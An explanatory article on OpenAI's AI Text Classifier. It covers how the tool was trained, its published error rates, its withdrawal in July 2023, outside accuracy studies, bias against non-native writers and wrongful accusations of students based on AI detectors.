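# OpenAI's AI Text Classifier and Its Withdrawal in July 2023

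## What the classifier was and how it was withdrawn

OpenAI's AI Text Classifier was a free web tool that estimated whether a person or an AI had written a piece of English text. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released it on 31 January 2023 and announced it in a blog post, *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023). The company later updated the post to say that, as of 20 July 2023, the classifier was no longer available "due to its low rate of accuracy".

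OpenAI released the classifier during a debate about students using ChatGPT for homework. ChatGPT had come out on 30 November 2022, and *ChatGPT just created a new tool to catch students trying to cheat* (O'Brien and Gecker, 2023), an Associated Press article, reported that several large American school districts, including New York City and Los Angeles, began to block it when pupils returned in January. Axios' *OpenAI releases tool to detect machine-written text* (2023) also presented the classifier as primarily a tool for educators. OpenAI hoped that good classifiers could counter automated misinformation campaigns and chatbots posing as people, as well as academic dishonesty.

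### How OpenAI built it

The classifier was a language model, a neural network that learns statistical patterns from large amounts of text. On launch day, Search Engine Land's *OpenAI launches new tool to detect AI-generated text* quoted the tool's page, which described it as a "fine-tuned GPT model". Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on a narrower task, in this case distinguishing human writing from AI writing.

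OpenAI trained the classifier on pairs of texts on the same topic, one written by a human and one by AI. To make the pairs, the company gathered texts that it believed people had written and split each into a prompt and a response. It then used a range of language models, its own and other organisations', to generate new responses to the same prompts. Because both texts in a pair shared a topic, the classifier had to rely on differences in the writing. If the human texts had been about football and the AI texts about chemistry, it could have scored well by telling the topics apart.

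According to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases AI text detector for ChatGPT and other models*, the human-written half came from Wikipedia, WebText and the InstructGPT demonstrations. WebText is the collection of web pages OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model. InstructGPT was a forerunner of ChatGPT, and the demonstrations were example answers that people had written to users' prompts. OpenAI warned that this mixture might not represent every kind of human writing.

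Nobody at OpenAI could say which differences the classifier had learned to use. "We don't fundamentally know what kind of pattern it pays attention to," Jan Leike, then head of the company's alignment team, told O'Brien and Gecker. Users and the people whose writing they checked therefore got a verdict without reasons.

OpenAI had released an earlier detector in 2019, alongside the largest version of GPT-2. It was built on RoBERTa, a language model from Facebook's researchers, and had a much narrower task than the classifier, which was to distinguish the output of the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 from WebText. It detected about 95% of that model's text. OpenAI judged this too low for the detector to be used alone, wanted it combined with metadata, human judgement and public education, and expected detection to get harder as models grew. Models were much larger by 2023, when OpenAI described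 the new classifier as significantly more reliable than the old detector on text from recent systems. This was a modest claim, since the old detector had not been trained on any text from those systems.

OpenAI published the GPT-2 detector's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, while accepting that this would help people evade it. It kept the classifier's weights private and offered only a web page. Anyone could still rework a text and resubmit it until the label changed, as OpenAI acknowledged in documentation quoted in the forum thread *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text!*.

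### What a user saw

A user with an OpenAI account pasted in at least 1,000 characters, roughly 150 to 250 words. The page accepted nothing shorter. Behind the page the model produced a score between 0 and 1, which the user never saw; the page turned it into one of five labels. The Decoder listed the cut-offs:

| Label | Score |
|---|---|
| Very unlikely to be AI-generated | below 0.1 |
| Unlikely to be AI-generated | 0.1 to 0.45 |
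| Unclear if it is AI-written | 0.45 to 0.9 |
| Possibly AI-generated | 0.9 to 0.98 |
| Likely AI-generated | above 0.98 |

OpenAI deliberately made the bands uneven so that the tool would call a text "likely" AI-generated only when the model's confidence was very high, which keeps wrongful flags down. A text that scored 0.85 was labeled "unclear", and the strongest label covered only the top 2% of the scale. As a result, the tool was often inconclusive. In the thread that announced the launch on OpenAI's community forum, *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text*, one early tester complained that in almost all cases the tool could not decide. A Search Engine Land writer got a more definite result, "very unlikely", when he pasted in the article he was writing about the tool.

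### The error rates and the limits OpenAI stated

OpenAI tested the classifier on what it called a challenge set of English texts, counting only the top label, "likely AI-generated", as a flag. The classifier flagged 26% of the AI-written texts (its true-positive rate) and wrongly flagged 9% of the human-written texts (its false-positive rate).

The two rates rise and fall together, so OpenAI could not have improved both by changing the threshold. A lower threshold for the top label would have caught more AI text but also labeled more human writing as AI-generated.

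OpenAI published these figures on the first day, along with a list of the classifier's weaknesses. It was very unreliable below 1,000 characters and could mislabel longer texts too. It did significantly worse in languages other than English and was unreliable on computer code. It could not tell who wrote very predictable text, such as a list of the first 1,000 prime numbers, which is the same whether a person or an AI writes it. People could also edit AI text to evade detection. OpenAI could retrain the classifier on successful evasions but did not know whether detectors would have an advantage in the long run.

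The last item on the list is the most serious for anyone who has to act on a result. Neural-network classifiers are poorly calibrated outside their training data, meaning their confidence no longer matches how often they are right. The classifier was sometimes extremely confident and wrong about writing very unlike its training examples. Requiring high confidence for the top label gives little protection against these errors, because it screens out only low-confidence mistakes.

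The Decoder reported that OpenAI had not tested the tool on student essays, automated disinformation campaigns, chat transcripts or texts that a person and an AI had written together. Student essays and disinformation were close to the uses OpenAI had named in its launch post.

OpenAI advised against using the classifier as a "primary decision-making tool" and recommended it only as a complement to other ways of establishing where a text came from. Leike told the reporters O'Brien and Gecker that the method "is imperfect and it will be wrong sometimes". According to the launch post, OpenAI released the tool to get feedback on whether imperfect detectors were useful. It put up a form for teachers, students, parents and administrators, and said it hoped to share improved methods later.

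### The withdrawal

OpenAI withdrew the classifier without a separate announcement. It added a short note to the top of the January blog post, and the classifier's address began to return a "Page not found" message. Regular users noticed the dead link before they had an explanation. On 22 July, Abdullah (2023), in *OpenAI quietly removes its AI detection tool*, could not tell whether the tool was temporarily down or permanently removed, and had found no official statement. On OpenAI's community forum, a user who relied on the classifier for work reported that the page had been missing for more than three days and asked for official confirmation. Another member suggested writing to the support address.

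Press coverage followed within days. *OpenAI Quietly Removes AI Writing Detector* (2023), on the trade site Voicebot, quoted the note on 24 July, and Times Higher Education published *OpenAI shelves chatbot text detector over accuracy concerns* (2023) on 26 July. Kelly wrote in CNN's *ChatGPT creator pulls AI detection tool due to ‘low rate of accuracy’* that the company had quietly shut the tool down the week before. Goodwin (2023) reproduced the note in full in *OpenAI’s AI Text Classifier no longer available*.

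It is unclear exactly when OpenAI posted the note. The note dates the withdrawal to 20 July, but it also mentions a commitment that the White House made public only on 21 July. Either OpenAI wrote the note knowing the announcement was coming, or it added the text afterwards. Abdullah found no explanation on 22 July, which weakly suggests the later date, but he may have looked only at the tool's own page. The note was certainly up by 24 July.

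### What the White House commitments covered

This commitment was one of eight that seven American companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, accepted in an agreement with the Biden administration. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) reported the agreement on Friday 21 July, the day after the classifier's official end. Several reporters saw a contradiction between the two events. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI Sunsets Generative AI Text Detection Tool* said OpenAI had dropped its detector days after vowing "to do just the opposite".

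The text of the agreement does not support that. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the fifth commitment obliges the companies to build "mechanisms that enable users to understand if audio or visual content is AI-generated", and it does not mention written text. The mechanisms it lists are provenance systems, which provide information about where a piece of content came from, and watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns that the generating system puts into the content and a matching tool can later find. The words "audio or visual" recur throughout the clause. One sentence, on tools to check whether "a particular piece of content" came from a company's own system, lacks the qualifier, but the commitment's title and stated goal concern sound and images.

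The pledge was also narrower than the classifier in two ways. Its provenance requirement applied only to models more powerful than any then released, including GPT-4. And the companies promised to identify the output of their own systems, whereas the classifier tried to recognise text from any developer's model using the text alone. OpenAI could have fully met the fifth commitment without building another text detector.

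The misreading came, understandably, from a short fact sheet that the White House also issued. The policy archive AGORA keeps it as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and the fact sheet's summary of the pledge refers only to "content". Silicon UK's *AI Firms Agree Safeguards, Including Watermarks For AI Content* reported that the watermarks would go on text as well as on images, audio and video. But an official who explained the pledge had told reporters that "it applies to audio and visual content", as quoted in The Star's *Tech titans promise watermarks to expose AI creations* (2023).

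OpenAI's withdrawal note makes the same distinction. For text, the company wrote that it was "researching more effective provenance techniques", but it promised no result. It used the word "commitment" only for audio and visual content, where it copied sixteen consecutive words from the White House heading. Because both statements appear in the same sentence, a quick reader could easily take the commitment as a promise to replace the classifier, though it didn't cover text.

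### Why release it and then remove it?

OpenAI said it withdrew the classifier because of its low accuracy, but the 26% and 9% figures had been public since the day it was released. The Decoder's *OpenAI discontinues its AI text detector due to lack of accuracy* observed that the unreliability "was known all along" and asked why OpenAI had released the detector at all. OpenAI's withdrawal note contained no new measurement, so it doesn't show whether the classifier had become less accurate since January or OpenAI had changed its standard for acceptable accuracy.

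The Decoder suggested that the release might have been a kind of "anti-marketing", meant to show the public that AI detectors, including OpenAI's, do not work. The article presented this as speculation and cited no document or insider. The theory is consistent with an earlier suggestion by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that text detectors might have a half-life of only a few months. However, OpenAI wrote in its launch post that good classifiers could be useful and that its work on detection would continue, which counts against the theory. The blunt warnings at launch do not support either view, since a company that sincerely wanted to test a weak tool would have published them too.

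A decline in accuracy is more plausible. OpenAI had found that the classifier did worse on text from larger models, and it released GPT-4 in March 2023, between the classifier's launch and withdrawal. If people were increasingly pasting in text from stronger models, the true-positive rate in July may well have been below the January figure, though OpenAI published nothing that would confirm this.

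Tom's Hardware argued that falsely accusing a human writer may do more harm than missing an AI text, and concluded that OpenAI was right to remove the tool. The article is unreliable on details (it says the classifier was built solely to detect OpenAI's own output, which the training data contradict), but its argument does not depend on them. However, that argument would justify withdrawing a detector with a 9% false-positive rate at any time, so it does not explain why OpenAI waited until July.

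The explanation best supported by OpenAI's own words is that the company released the classifier to learn whether an imperfect detector was useful, and stopped offering it after six months. In the note, OpenAI said it was working to incorporate the feedback it had received, but it did not say what that feedback was, such as whether teachers had complained of false accusations or had simply found the labels too vague to use.

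## How accurate the classifier was in tests

Either complaint would have been fair, given OpenAI's own numbers. The 26% and 9% figures cover only the top label, "likely AI-generated". The Decoder also listed the classifier's challenge set results for all five labels, and these look worse than the two headline figures.

| Label | Share of human texts | Share of AI texts | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
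| Very unlikely | 5% | 2% | 0.40 |
| Unlikely | 15% | 10% | 0.67 |
| Unclear | 50% | 34% | 0.68 |
| Possibly | 21% | 28% | 1.33 |
| Likely | 9% | 26% | 2.89 |

The last column gives each label's likelihood ratio, which is the AI share divided by the human share. It shows how many times as often the classifier gave that label to AI-written text as to human-written text. A label with a ratio of 1 would be no evidence either way. "Likely", the classifier's strongest verdict, has a ratio of 2.9, while "possibly" has a ratio of only 1.3. The ratios for "unlikely" and "unclear" are practically equal, so the data gave a teacher no reason to find "unlikely" more reassuring than "unclear".

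In this test, the classifier labeled half of the human-written texts "unclear". It gave only 20% one of the two labels that pointed to a human author, and 30% one of the two that pointed to AI. The strongest AI label alone went to 9% of the human-written texts, a high rate by commercial standards. The detector company Pangram, in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024), called a competitor's false-positive rate of 9.24% "simply too high to be practical", though it had an obvious interest in saying so.

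### Familiar and unfamiliar text

OpenAI also reported the classifier's AUC ("area under the curve"), which does not depend on where the boundaries between labels lie. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random AI-written text above a random human-written one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. The classifier's AUC was 0.97 on a validation set and 0.66 on the challenge set.

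Developers normally take a validation set from the same sources as the training data but don't train on it. The 0.97 therefore shows how well the classifier did on familiar kinds of writing, where it ranked about 3 pairs in 100 in the wrong order. On the challenge set, it ranked about 34 in 100 in the wrong order. OpenAI acknowledged that the classifier did worse on text from larger models and that its confidence was unreliable on writing unlike its training data. Both weaknesses would produce such a fall, but the published figures do not separate their effects.

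The table of labels is enough to reproduce most of the 0.66. Suppose someone draws one AI text and one human text at random from the challenge set. An AI text with the label "likely" outranks the 91% of human texts that have a lower label, one with "possibly" outranks 70% of them, and so on down the table. The chance that the AI text has the higher label is

0.26 × 0.91 + 0.28 × 0.70 + 0.34 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.506.

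The two texts share a label in another 26.8% of draws. Counting each tie as half a success gives 0.506 + 0.134 = 0.64. The remaining 0.02 comes from differences between scores within a band, so users lost very little by not seeing the scores. The scores separated human from AI text poorly, and no other cut-offs would have changed that.

The GPT-2 detector's AUC fell even further, from 0.95 on validation text to 0.43 on the challenge set. This is worse than guessing, which would give 0.5. Given one human text and one AI text, the detector scored the human text as more AI-like 57% of the time. The features it had learned to recognise in GPT-2's output were apparently slightly less common in newer AI text than in human writing.

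A detector with a high AUC can still miss most AI text when its false-positive rate is kept low. *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* (2024) describes one with an AUC of 0.89 that caught less than 20% of the AI text in one task at a 1% false-positive rate. OpenAI's classifier had a lower AUC and caught 26% of AI text at a 9% false-positive rate. It would have caught even less at a threshold strict enough for accusations against individuals.

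### Tests by outside researchers

Outside researchers soon tried the classifier on coursework and mixed texts, which OpenAI had not tested. Each team had to decide which labels counted as a flag, and several counted "possibly" as well as "likely". Those teams' results should be compared with OpenAI's results counted the same way, which are 54% of AI texts caught and 30% of human texts wrongly flagged.

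The results of the largest test were close to OpenAI's headline rates. Pegoraro, Kumari and colleagues (2023), in *To ChatGPT, or not to ChatGPT*, collected about 131,500 answers by people and by ChatGPT to questions on medicine, finance and general topics. They kept roughly a tenth, choosing the answers that were most and least alike. The classifier caught 31.9% of the ChatGPT answers and wrongly flagged 8.2% of the human ones, a likelihood ratio of 3.9. No tool they tested caught half of the ChatGPT answers. OpenAI's 2019 detector caught 7.2%, which supports the company's claim that the classifier was better on text from newer AI models.

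The classifier did better on real coursework. *Perception, performance, and detectability of conversational artificial intelligence across 32 university courses* (Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested it on answers to questions from courses at New York University Abu Dhabi. Lecturers supplied the questions and three student answers to each, and ChatGPT answered each question three times. After excluding answers that consisted only of equations, the researchers ran the classifier on answers to 280 questions. They counted "possibly" and "likely" as flags and "unclear" as a verdict of human, on the principle that a student is innocent until proven otherwise. The classifier flagged 5% of the student answers and 51% of ChatGPT's. Counted the same way, OpenAI's own figures were 30% for human text and 54% for AI text, so the students' answers were evidently much easier to recognise as human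 than the human-written texts in OpenAI's challenge set.

In *On the Detectability of ChatGPT Content* (2023), Liu, Yao and colleagues varied how much ChatGPT contributed to abstracts of research papers in computer science, physics, and the humanities and social sciences. ChatGPT either wrote an abstract from the paper's title, completed the second half of a human abstract, or polished a whole human abstract sentence by sentence. For each task and field, the team gave the classifier 300 pairs of human and ChatGPT texts.

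The classifier caught 81% of the fully AI-written abstracts in computer science, 70% in physics and 63% in the humanities and social sciences. For second halves written by AI, the figures were 64%, 24% and 27%. For polished abstracts, they were between 4% and 6%.

The figures for polished text are low partly because Liu and colleagues counted "unclear" as an error, regardless of who wrote the text. The classifier gave that answer for more than half of the polished abstracts. It was arguably the right answer, because the content and order of a polished abstract come from a person and the wording comes from ChatGPT. Still, a teacher whose rules forbade AI polishing would have learned almost nothing from the tool.

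The same rule makes the results for human abstracts look more alarming than they were. In the comparison with fully AI-written abstracts, the classifier judged only 51% of the human computer science abstracts correctly, but it labelled nearly all the rest "unclear". It labelled under 4% "possibly" AI-written and none "likely". Across all tasks and fields, it gave one of these two AI labels to between 1% and 11% of human abstracts. If only "likely" counts as a flag, as it did for OpenAI, the classifier caught 12% to 31% of the fully AI-written abstracts, about the same share as on the challenge set. It wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the human abstracts in the same comparison, a far lower rate than on the challenge set.

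*Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text* (Weber-Wulff, Anohina-Naumeca and colleagues, 2023) used only 54 documents, but the origin of each was known. Nine researchers each wrote one text in English and one in another language, which they then machine-translated. Each also generated four texts with ChatGPT, edited one by hand and ran another through a paraphrasing tool. None of the human texts had been online, so no language model could have seen them in training.

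The classifier judged 29 of the 54 documents correctly by the strictest standard, under which an AI text had to receive "likely" and a human text "very unlikely". That tied it for eighth among 14 tools. It flagged none of the 18 human texts, even with "possibly" counted as a flag. It missed 16 of the 36 AI texts, labelling them "unclear", "unlikely" or "very unlikely". Most of the misses were texts that a person had edited or software had paraphrased. Other studies also found that such rewriting makes AI text harder to detect.

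In this test, the GPT-2 detector judged 39 documents correctly, ten more than the classifier, although it wrongly flagged two human texts. OpenAI had described the GPT-2 detector as less reliable on recent AI text, and Pegoraro and colleagues also found that the classifier did better. The classifier's results were inconsistent too. It fully recognised two of nine unedited ChatGPT texts in one set and seven of nine in another, though the team had prepared both sets in the same way. When the researchers suspected a mistake and resubmitted some documents, the tools gave different values for the same text.

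The most damaging result came from *Evaluating the efficacy of AI content detection tools* (Elkhatat, Elsaid and Almeer, 2023), which tested the classifier on the introductions of five lab reports that chemical engineering students had submitted in 2018, years before ChatGPT. The classifier rated four of them "likely" AI-generated and one "possibly". It also gave "likely" to all 15 passages on cooling towers that ChatGPT had written with GPT-3.5. For 15 passages by the newer GPT-4, it gave "likely" to three, "possibly" to ten and "unclear" to two. It therefore rated four of the five student introductions as more likely to be AI-generated than 12 of the 15 GPT-4 passages.

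Elkhatat and colleagues asked ChatGPT for "around 100 words", perhaps 600 or 700 characters in technical English, but the classifier's page required at least 1,000. *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* left the classifier out of its comparison because all of its texts were too short. Elkhatat and colleagues may have received longer texts than they asked for, or submitted several passages together, but they don't explain this or give the length of the five human samples. If their texts only just reached the minimum, the classifier had little to work with. A similar doubt applies to the half-abstracts of Liu and colleagues, who found that shorter inputs more often produced a wrong or "unclear" verdict.

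### Why false positives ranged from none to all

The table below shows the results that can be compared, with "possibly" and "likely" both counted as flags. For Liu and colleagues, it gives the range across the three fields for fully AI-written abstracts and their paired human abstracts.

| Test | Human texts flagged | AI texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, challenge set | 30% | 54% |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, coursework | 5% | 51% |
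| Liu and colleagues, abstracts | 2–4% | 63–81% |
| Weber-Wulff and colleagues, essays | 0 of 18 | 20 of 36 |
| Elkhatat and colleagues, engineering texts | 5 of 5 | 28 of 30 |

Chance accounts for some of the spread in these results. If the classifier's true false-positive rate on texts like those of Weber-Wulff and colleagues had been 15%, it would still have flagged none of 18 about one time in twenty. If its true rate on lab reports had been 55%, it would have flagged all five about one time in twenty. But chance is unlikely to have produced both results from a single underlying rate. The five lab reports also came from students in one subject, so they may all have shared whatever feature misled the classifier.

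Some of the results depend heavily on which labels count as flags, but the most extreme ones hardly do. If "possibly" is not counted, OpenAI's false-positive rate falls from 30% to 9%. The number of lab reports flagged falls only from five of five to four of five, and Weber-Wulff and colleagues' result doesn't change because it included no flags.

The human documents that Weber-Wulff and colleagues wrote were about 10,000 characters long, ten times the classifier's minimum, and OpenAI had found that reliability typically improved with length. The classifier rated 17 of the 18 "very unlikely" to be AI-written, its most favourable label, which only 5% of the human texts in the challenge set received. The ChatGPT documents could be as short as 2,000 characters, so the lengths used in the test favoured the classifier more on human writing than on AI writing.

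The introduction to a lab report restates standard definitions in standard phrases, so it resembles the highly predictable writing that OpenAI had said the classifier could not judge. It also differs from most of the web pages and encyclopedia articles in the training data. These two traits are the most plausible explanation for the five flags, but nobody can confirm it because OpenAI did not know which patterns the classifier relied on.

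*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) found, on a much larger scale, that a different detector's false positive rate also depended on the kind of text. The study set the detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of human text in a benchmark. In a control collection of web pages, where the study counted every flag as false, the detector then flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual pages. The false positives clustered on particular websites, which suggested that page templates were triggering the detector. OpenAI's 9% false positive rate likewise came from its challenge set, and a school had no grounds for assuming that it would hold for its own students' essays.

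### Non-native writers

The best-known evidence on how detectors treat students who write in a second language comes from Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. They ran seven detectors on 91 human-written essays from a Chinese website for people preparing for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on 88 human-written essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones as AI-written. All seven detectors flagged 18 of the TOEFL essays, and at least one flagged 89 of the 91.

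Liang and colleagues traced the difference to perplexity, a measure of how hard it is for a language model to predict a text's words. Many detectors treat low perplexity as a sign of AI writing, and people with a smaller vocabulary tend to write more predictable sentences. To test this, the team asked ChatGPT to rewrite the TOEFL essays with a native speaker's word choices, and the average false-positive rate fell from 61% to 12%. When ChatGPT simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, their false-positive rate rose from 5% to 57%. The essays' subjects and arguments stayed the same, so the wording must have caused most of the change.

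The samples were small, and essays by test-takers in China and by American schoolchildren differ in more than the writers' first language. But the systematic review *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity* also found more false positives for non-native writers across six other experiments, with a median rate of 55.7%, compared with 3.2% for native writers.

The 61% is not a finding about the classifier. Liang and colleagues list one of their seven tools simply as "OpenAI", but the web address they give for it is that of the GPT-2 detector's public demonstration page. Weber-Wulff and colleagues list the same address under the GPT-2 detector's name and give a different one for the classifier, which they tested separately. The two tools are easy to confuse, especially because the classifier was also online when Liang and colleagues ran their tests in March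 2023.

The study by Liang and colleagues therefore contains no result for the classifier. The nearest evidence comes from Weber-Wulff and colleagues, who wrote nine documents in other languages and translated them by machine. The classifier flagged none of them, while the GPT-2 detector flagged two. However, machine-translated English differs from a language learner's English, and nine documents are too few to show that the classifier was fair to non-native writers.

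## What happened when detectors were used on students

When a detector flags an essay, the probability that AI wrote it depends on both the detector's error rates and the base rate, which is the share of AI-written essays among all those the teacher checks.

### How often a flag would be right

Suppose a school runs 200 essays through the classifier, and AI wrote 20 of them. At the rates OpenAI measured on its challenge set, the classifier would label about 5 of the 20 AI-written essays and about 16 of the 180 human-written ones "likely AI-generated." It would not flag the other 15 AI-written essays. The label is some evidence of cheating, since it raises the chance that AI wrote an essay from 10% to about 24%, but about three-quarters of the students flagged would be honest.

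For a base rate of p, the share of flags that are right is

0.26p / (0.26p + 0.09(1 − p)).

Half the flags are right when p = 0.09/0.35, or about 26%. (The match with the 26% true-positive rate is a coincidence.) Below that base rate, most flags fall on honest students. Counting "possibly" as a flag too lowers the share of correct flags to 17% in the example, where the two labels together fall on about 11 AI-written essays and 54 honest ones.

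| Share of essays written by AI | Correct flags, "likely" only | Correct flags, "possibly" or "likely" |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | 9% |
| 10% | 24% | 17% |
| 25% | 49% | 38% |
| 50% | 74% | 64% |

OpenAI did not measure the classifier's rates on student essays. At the rates Ibrahim and colleagues found for university coursework, counting both labels, the same example would give about 10 correct flags and 9 wrong ones. A teacher in 2023 could not tell which rates applied to a particular class, or what the base rate was. Surveys of AI use don't supply the base rate, because using AI for schoolwork covers much more than having it write an essay. DeJager's *84% of students use AI for homework* (2026), for example, takes its headline figure from a College Board survey of American high-school students about schoolwork in general.

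### The accusations of spring 2023

No confirmed case has surfaced of a teacher using the classifier against a named student. *Accused* (Gorichanaz, 2023) studied how students respond to accusations of using AI, based on 49 threads that college students posted on Reddit between December 2022 and June 2023. Twenty-five of the posts named the tool behind the accusation, which was Turnitin's detector in 15, ChatGPT in six and the detector GPTZero in four. The other 24 named no tool, so the classifier may have played a part in some of them. The study mentions only one use of an OpenAI detector, by a student who ran a professor's assignment descriptions through it and found that a few scored higher than the student's work.

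The classifier's vague labels may explain its absence, since a result of "unclear" is a poor basis for accusing a student. Turnitin also had the advantage that many universities already used its plagiarism checker when it added an AI detector in April 2023.

The most widely reported accusation relied on ChatGPT itself rather than a text detector. In May 2023 Jared Mumm, an agriculture instructor at Texas A&M University–Commerce, told his class they would all receive an incomplete grade. In an email that NBC News verified with the university, he explained that he had pasted their final assignments into ChatGPT and asked whether it had written them. According to NBC 5's *TAMU-Commerce Instructor Accuses Class of Using ChatGPT on Final Assignments*, he tested each paper twice, and ChatGPT responded that it had written every one. ChatGPT cannot recognise its own output in this way. When a Forbes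 writer pasted in his own sentences and asked the same question, it responded that it had written those too.

Some early reports said students were failing the class and losing their diplomas. Texas A&M University-Commerce denied both claims, saying that some students had received a temporary "X" while the professor, Mumm, looked into their work. By then the university had exonerated several students, one had admitted using ChatGPT in the course, and several others had chosen to write a new assignment. KETR's *ChatGPT episode at A&M-Commerce receives national attention on social media* (2023) reported that Mumm later reversed his position, and by August most of the class had been cleared, according to Fortune (2023). The university still announced that it was working to adopt AI detection tools.

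GPTZero was the detector used on William Quarterman, a final-year student at the University of California, Davis. He checked his mark on a take-home history exam and found a zero and an accusation of cheating, as he recalled in Tech & Learning's *He Was Falsely Accused of Using AI*. His professor had also referred him to the university's disciplinary office. A USA Today report, excerpted by the UCLA Faculty Association (2023), quoted him saying the process gave him "full-blown panic attacks". *How Does a Tool That Detects Cheating With ChatGPT Grapple* (Mollenkamp, 2023) reports that the university dropped the case after he produced his Google Doc's edit history. Louise Stivers, another Davis student, went through the same process after detection software flagged her work. She called it a "huge waste of time" in an interview quoted by Futurism.

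*It is too easy to falsely accuse a student of using AI* (Sokol, 2023) describes a London case from the same spring. A first-year student, whom Sokol calls Emily, submitted a 1,300-word essay on a film by Pedro Almodóvar. When she logged in for her mark, she found that the university had flagged the essay as AI-generated, solely because of a Turnitin report.

These accounts show how wrongful accusations harmed students. The student usually had to prove authorship, and the best proof was a record of the writing process. Many students in Gorichanaz's threads had kept no notes or outlines, and commenters advised them to record their screens in future. One student reported that a professor had told the class to rewrite any wrongly flagged work until the software passed it.

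Case reports cannot show how often students are falsely accused. In Gorichanaz's collection, 38 of the 49 students said the accusation was false, but nobody checked their accounts, and a wrongly accused student has more reason to ask strangers for help than a guilty one. *Unpacking Generative AI in Education* (2025), a later study of Reddit posts, counted 108 posts from students who said they had been falsely accused and 118 from teachers who believed they had found cheating, but these counts also depend on who chose to post.

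### Demand for detectors and OpenAI's later advice

Turnitin, like OpenAI before it, warns users about its own detector. It says the tool should not be the "sole basis for adverse actions against a student", according to ABA Journal's *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet*. Universities still adopted such tools widely. In July 2023, Times Higher Education reported that Turnitin's detector had checked 65 million essays in three months. If people wrote 90% of those essays, a false-positive rate of 1% would wrongly flag more than half a million of them.

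Gorichanaz did a similar calculation for Copyleaks, a company that advertised a false-positive rate of 0.02%. At a university where 20,000 students each submit 20 assignments, that rate would still produce 80 false accusations. The 9% rate of OpenAI's classifier would produce 36,000 wrongful flags if students wrote all the work themselves.

In September 2023, shortly after withdrawing the classifier, OpenAI gave teachers much blunter advice. Ars Technica's *OpenAI admits that AI writing detectors don’t work* quoted its answer on whether detectors work, "In short, no." OpenAI added that no tool, including its own, had proved reliable. It later softened the answer to "In short, not in our experience", which appears in the September 2026 version of its page *How can educators respond to students presenting AI-generated content as their own?* There, OpenAI declines to comment on other developers'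 tools. The page is not entirely consistent, since OpenAI also says in passing that detectors cannot accurately identify AI-generated content.

OpenAI reports there that a detector it tried to train labelled Shakespeare and the Declaration of Independence as AI-generated. It also saw signs that the detector could disproportionately affect students learning English and those who write in a formulaic or concise style. OpenAI gives no figures and does not say whether this detector was the classifier. It also addresses the mistake made at Texas A&M–Commerce, saying that ChatGPT's answers about whether it wrote an essay "are random and have no basis in fact". OpenAI suggests that teachers instead ask students to share their ChatGPT conversations, which can show how they used it, though this helps only with students who disclose their use.

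### Schools and courts up to 2026

American schoolteachers' use of detectors has grown since then. In *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025), a survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties organisation, 43% of teachers of grades 6 to 12 said they regularly used AI detectors in the 2024–25 school year, up from 39% a year earlier. Another 27% had tried them. *College Faculty Perceptions of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Higher Education* (Angehr, Bloem and colleagues, 2026) found that 33% of college faculty had used AI to detect plagiarism or dishonesty, a broader category than AI-written text. The figure was 17 percentage points higher at colleges that admit every applicant than at the most selective ones.

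Student surveys are a better guide than case reports to how common false accusations are. K-12 Dive reported that one in five students told the Center for Democracy & Technology that they or someone they knew had faced an accusation that was unproven or turned out to be wrong. In another survey, 10% of American teenagers said a teacher had falsely accused them of using AI. Black teenagers reported this at twice the rate of white and Latino teenagers. Both surveys rely on students' own accounts and don't separate accusations based on a detector from those based on a teacher's suspicion.

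School policies on AI detectors vary. Broward County in Florida is paying more than $550,000 for three years of Turnitin, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2025). Prince George's County in Maryland doesn't pay for detectors and advises teachers not to rely on them. One of its teachers used one anyway and accused a student of using AI, according to NPR's *Teachers Are Using Software To See If Students Used AI* (2025). The teacher withdrew the accusation after a meeting with the student's mother, but the student now runs all her homework through several detectors before handing it in.

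In January 2026 a New York court ordered Adelphi University to clear the record of Orion Newby, an autistic first-year student who had received a zero for a history essay after Turnitin scored it as 100% AI-generated. Newby denied using AI, and his parents ran the essay through two other detectors, which gave a 0% chance of AI authorship. Adelphi found him responsible and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026), Justice Randy Sue Marber annulled the finding as "without valid basis and devoid of reason."

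Marber based her decision mainly on an email in which the professor, after the finding, encouraged Newby to tell the integrity office that AI had not written his essay. She also faulted Adelphi's procedure because the university gave Newby no chance to consult an adviser and let the same official decide the case and the appeal. She did not rule on Turnitin's accuracy, but she criticised Adelphi for failing to consider the two favourable detector results, which suggests that she saw detector scores as relevant evidence, at least when they help the accused.

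The law firm Steptoe contrasts this case with *Yang v. Neprash*, in which a federal court in 2025 dismissed a suit by a doctoral student expelled by the University of Minnesota. The professor had relied on differences from the student's earlier writing and on ideas the class had not covered, without using a detector. The student had received detailed notice, an advocate and an appeal. Steptoe advises universities to treat a detector's flag as a lead to follow up with the student. It cites one AI company's quick withdrawal of its own detector, evidently OpenAI's classifier, as a reason for caution.

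### Autistic writers

Newby's case raises the question of whether detectors flag autistic people's writing more often than other people's. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, tested this on about 60,000 Reddit posts, some from forums for autistic people and the rest from general forums with similar personal stories. They used OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 detector, which flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. Because the detector flagged shorter posts more often, they then cut about 33,000 longer posts to 300 words each, and the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%.

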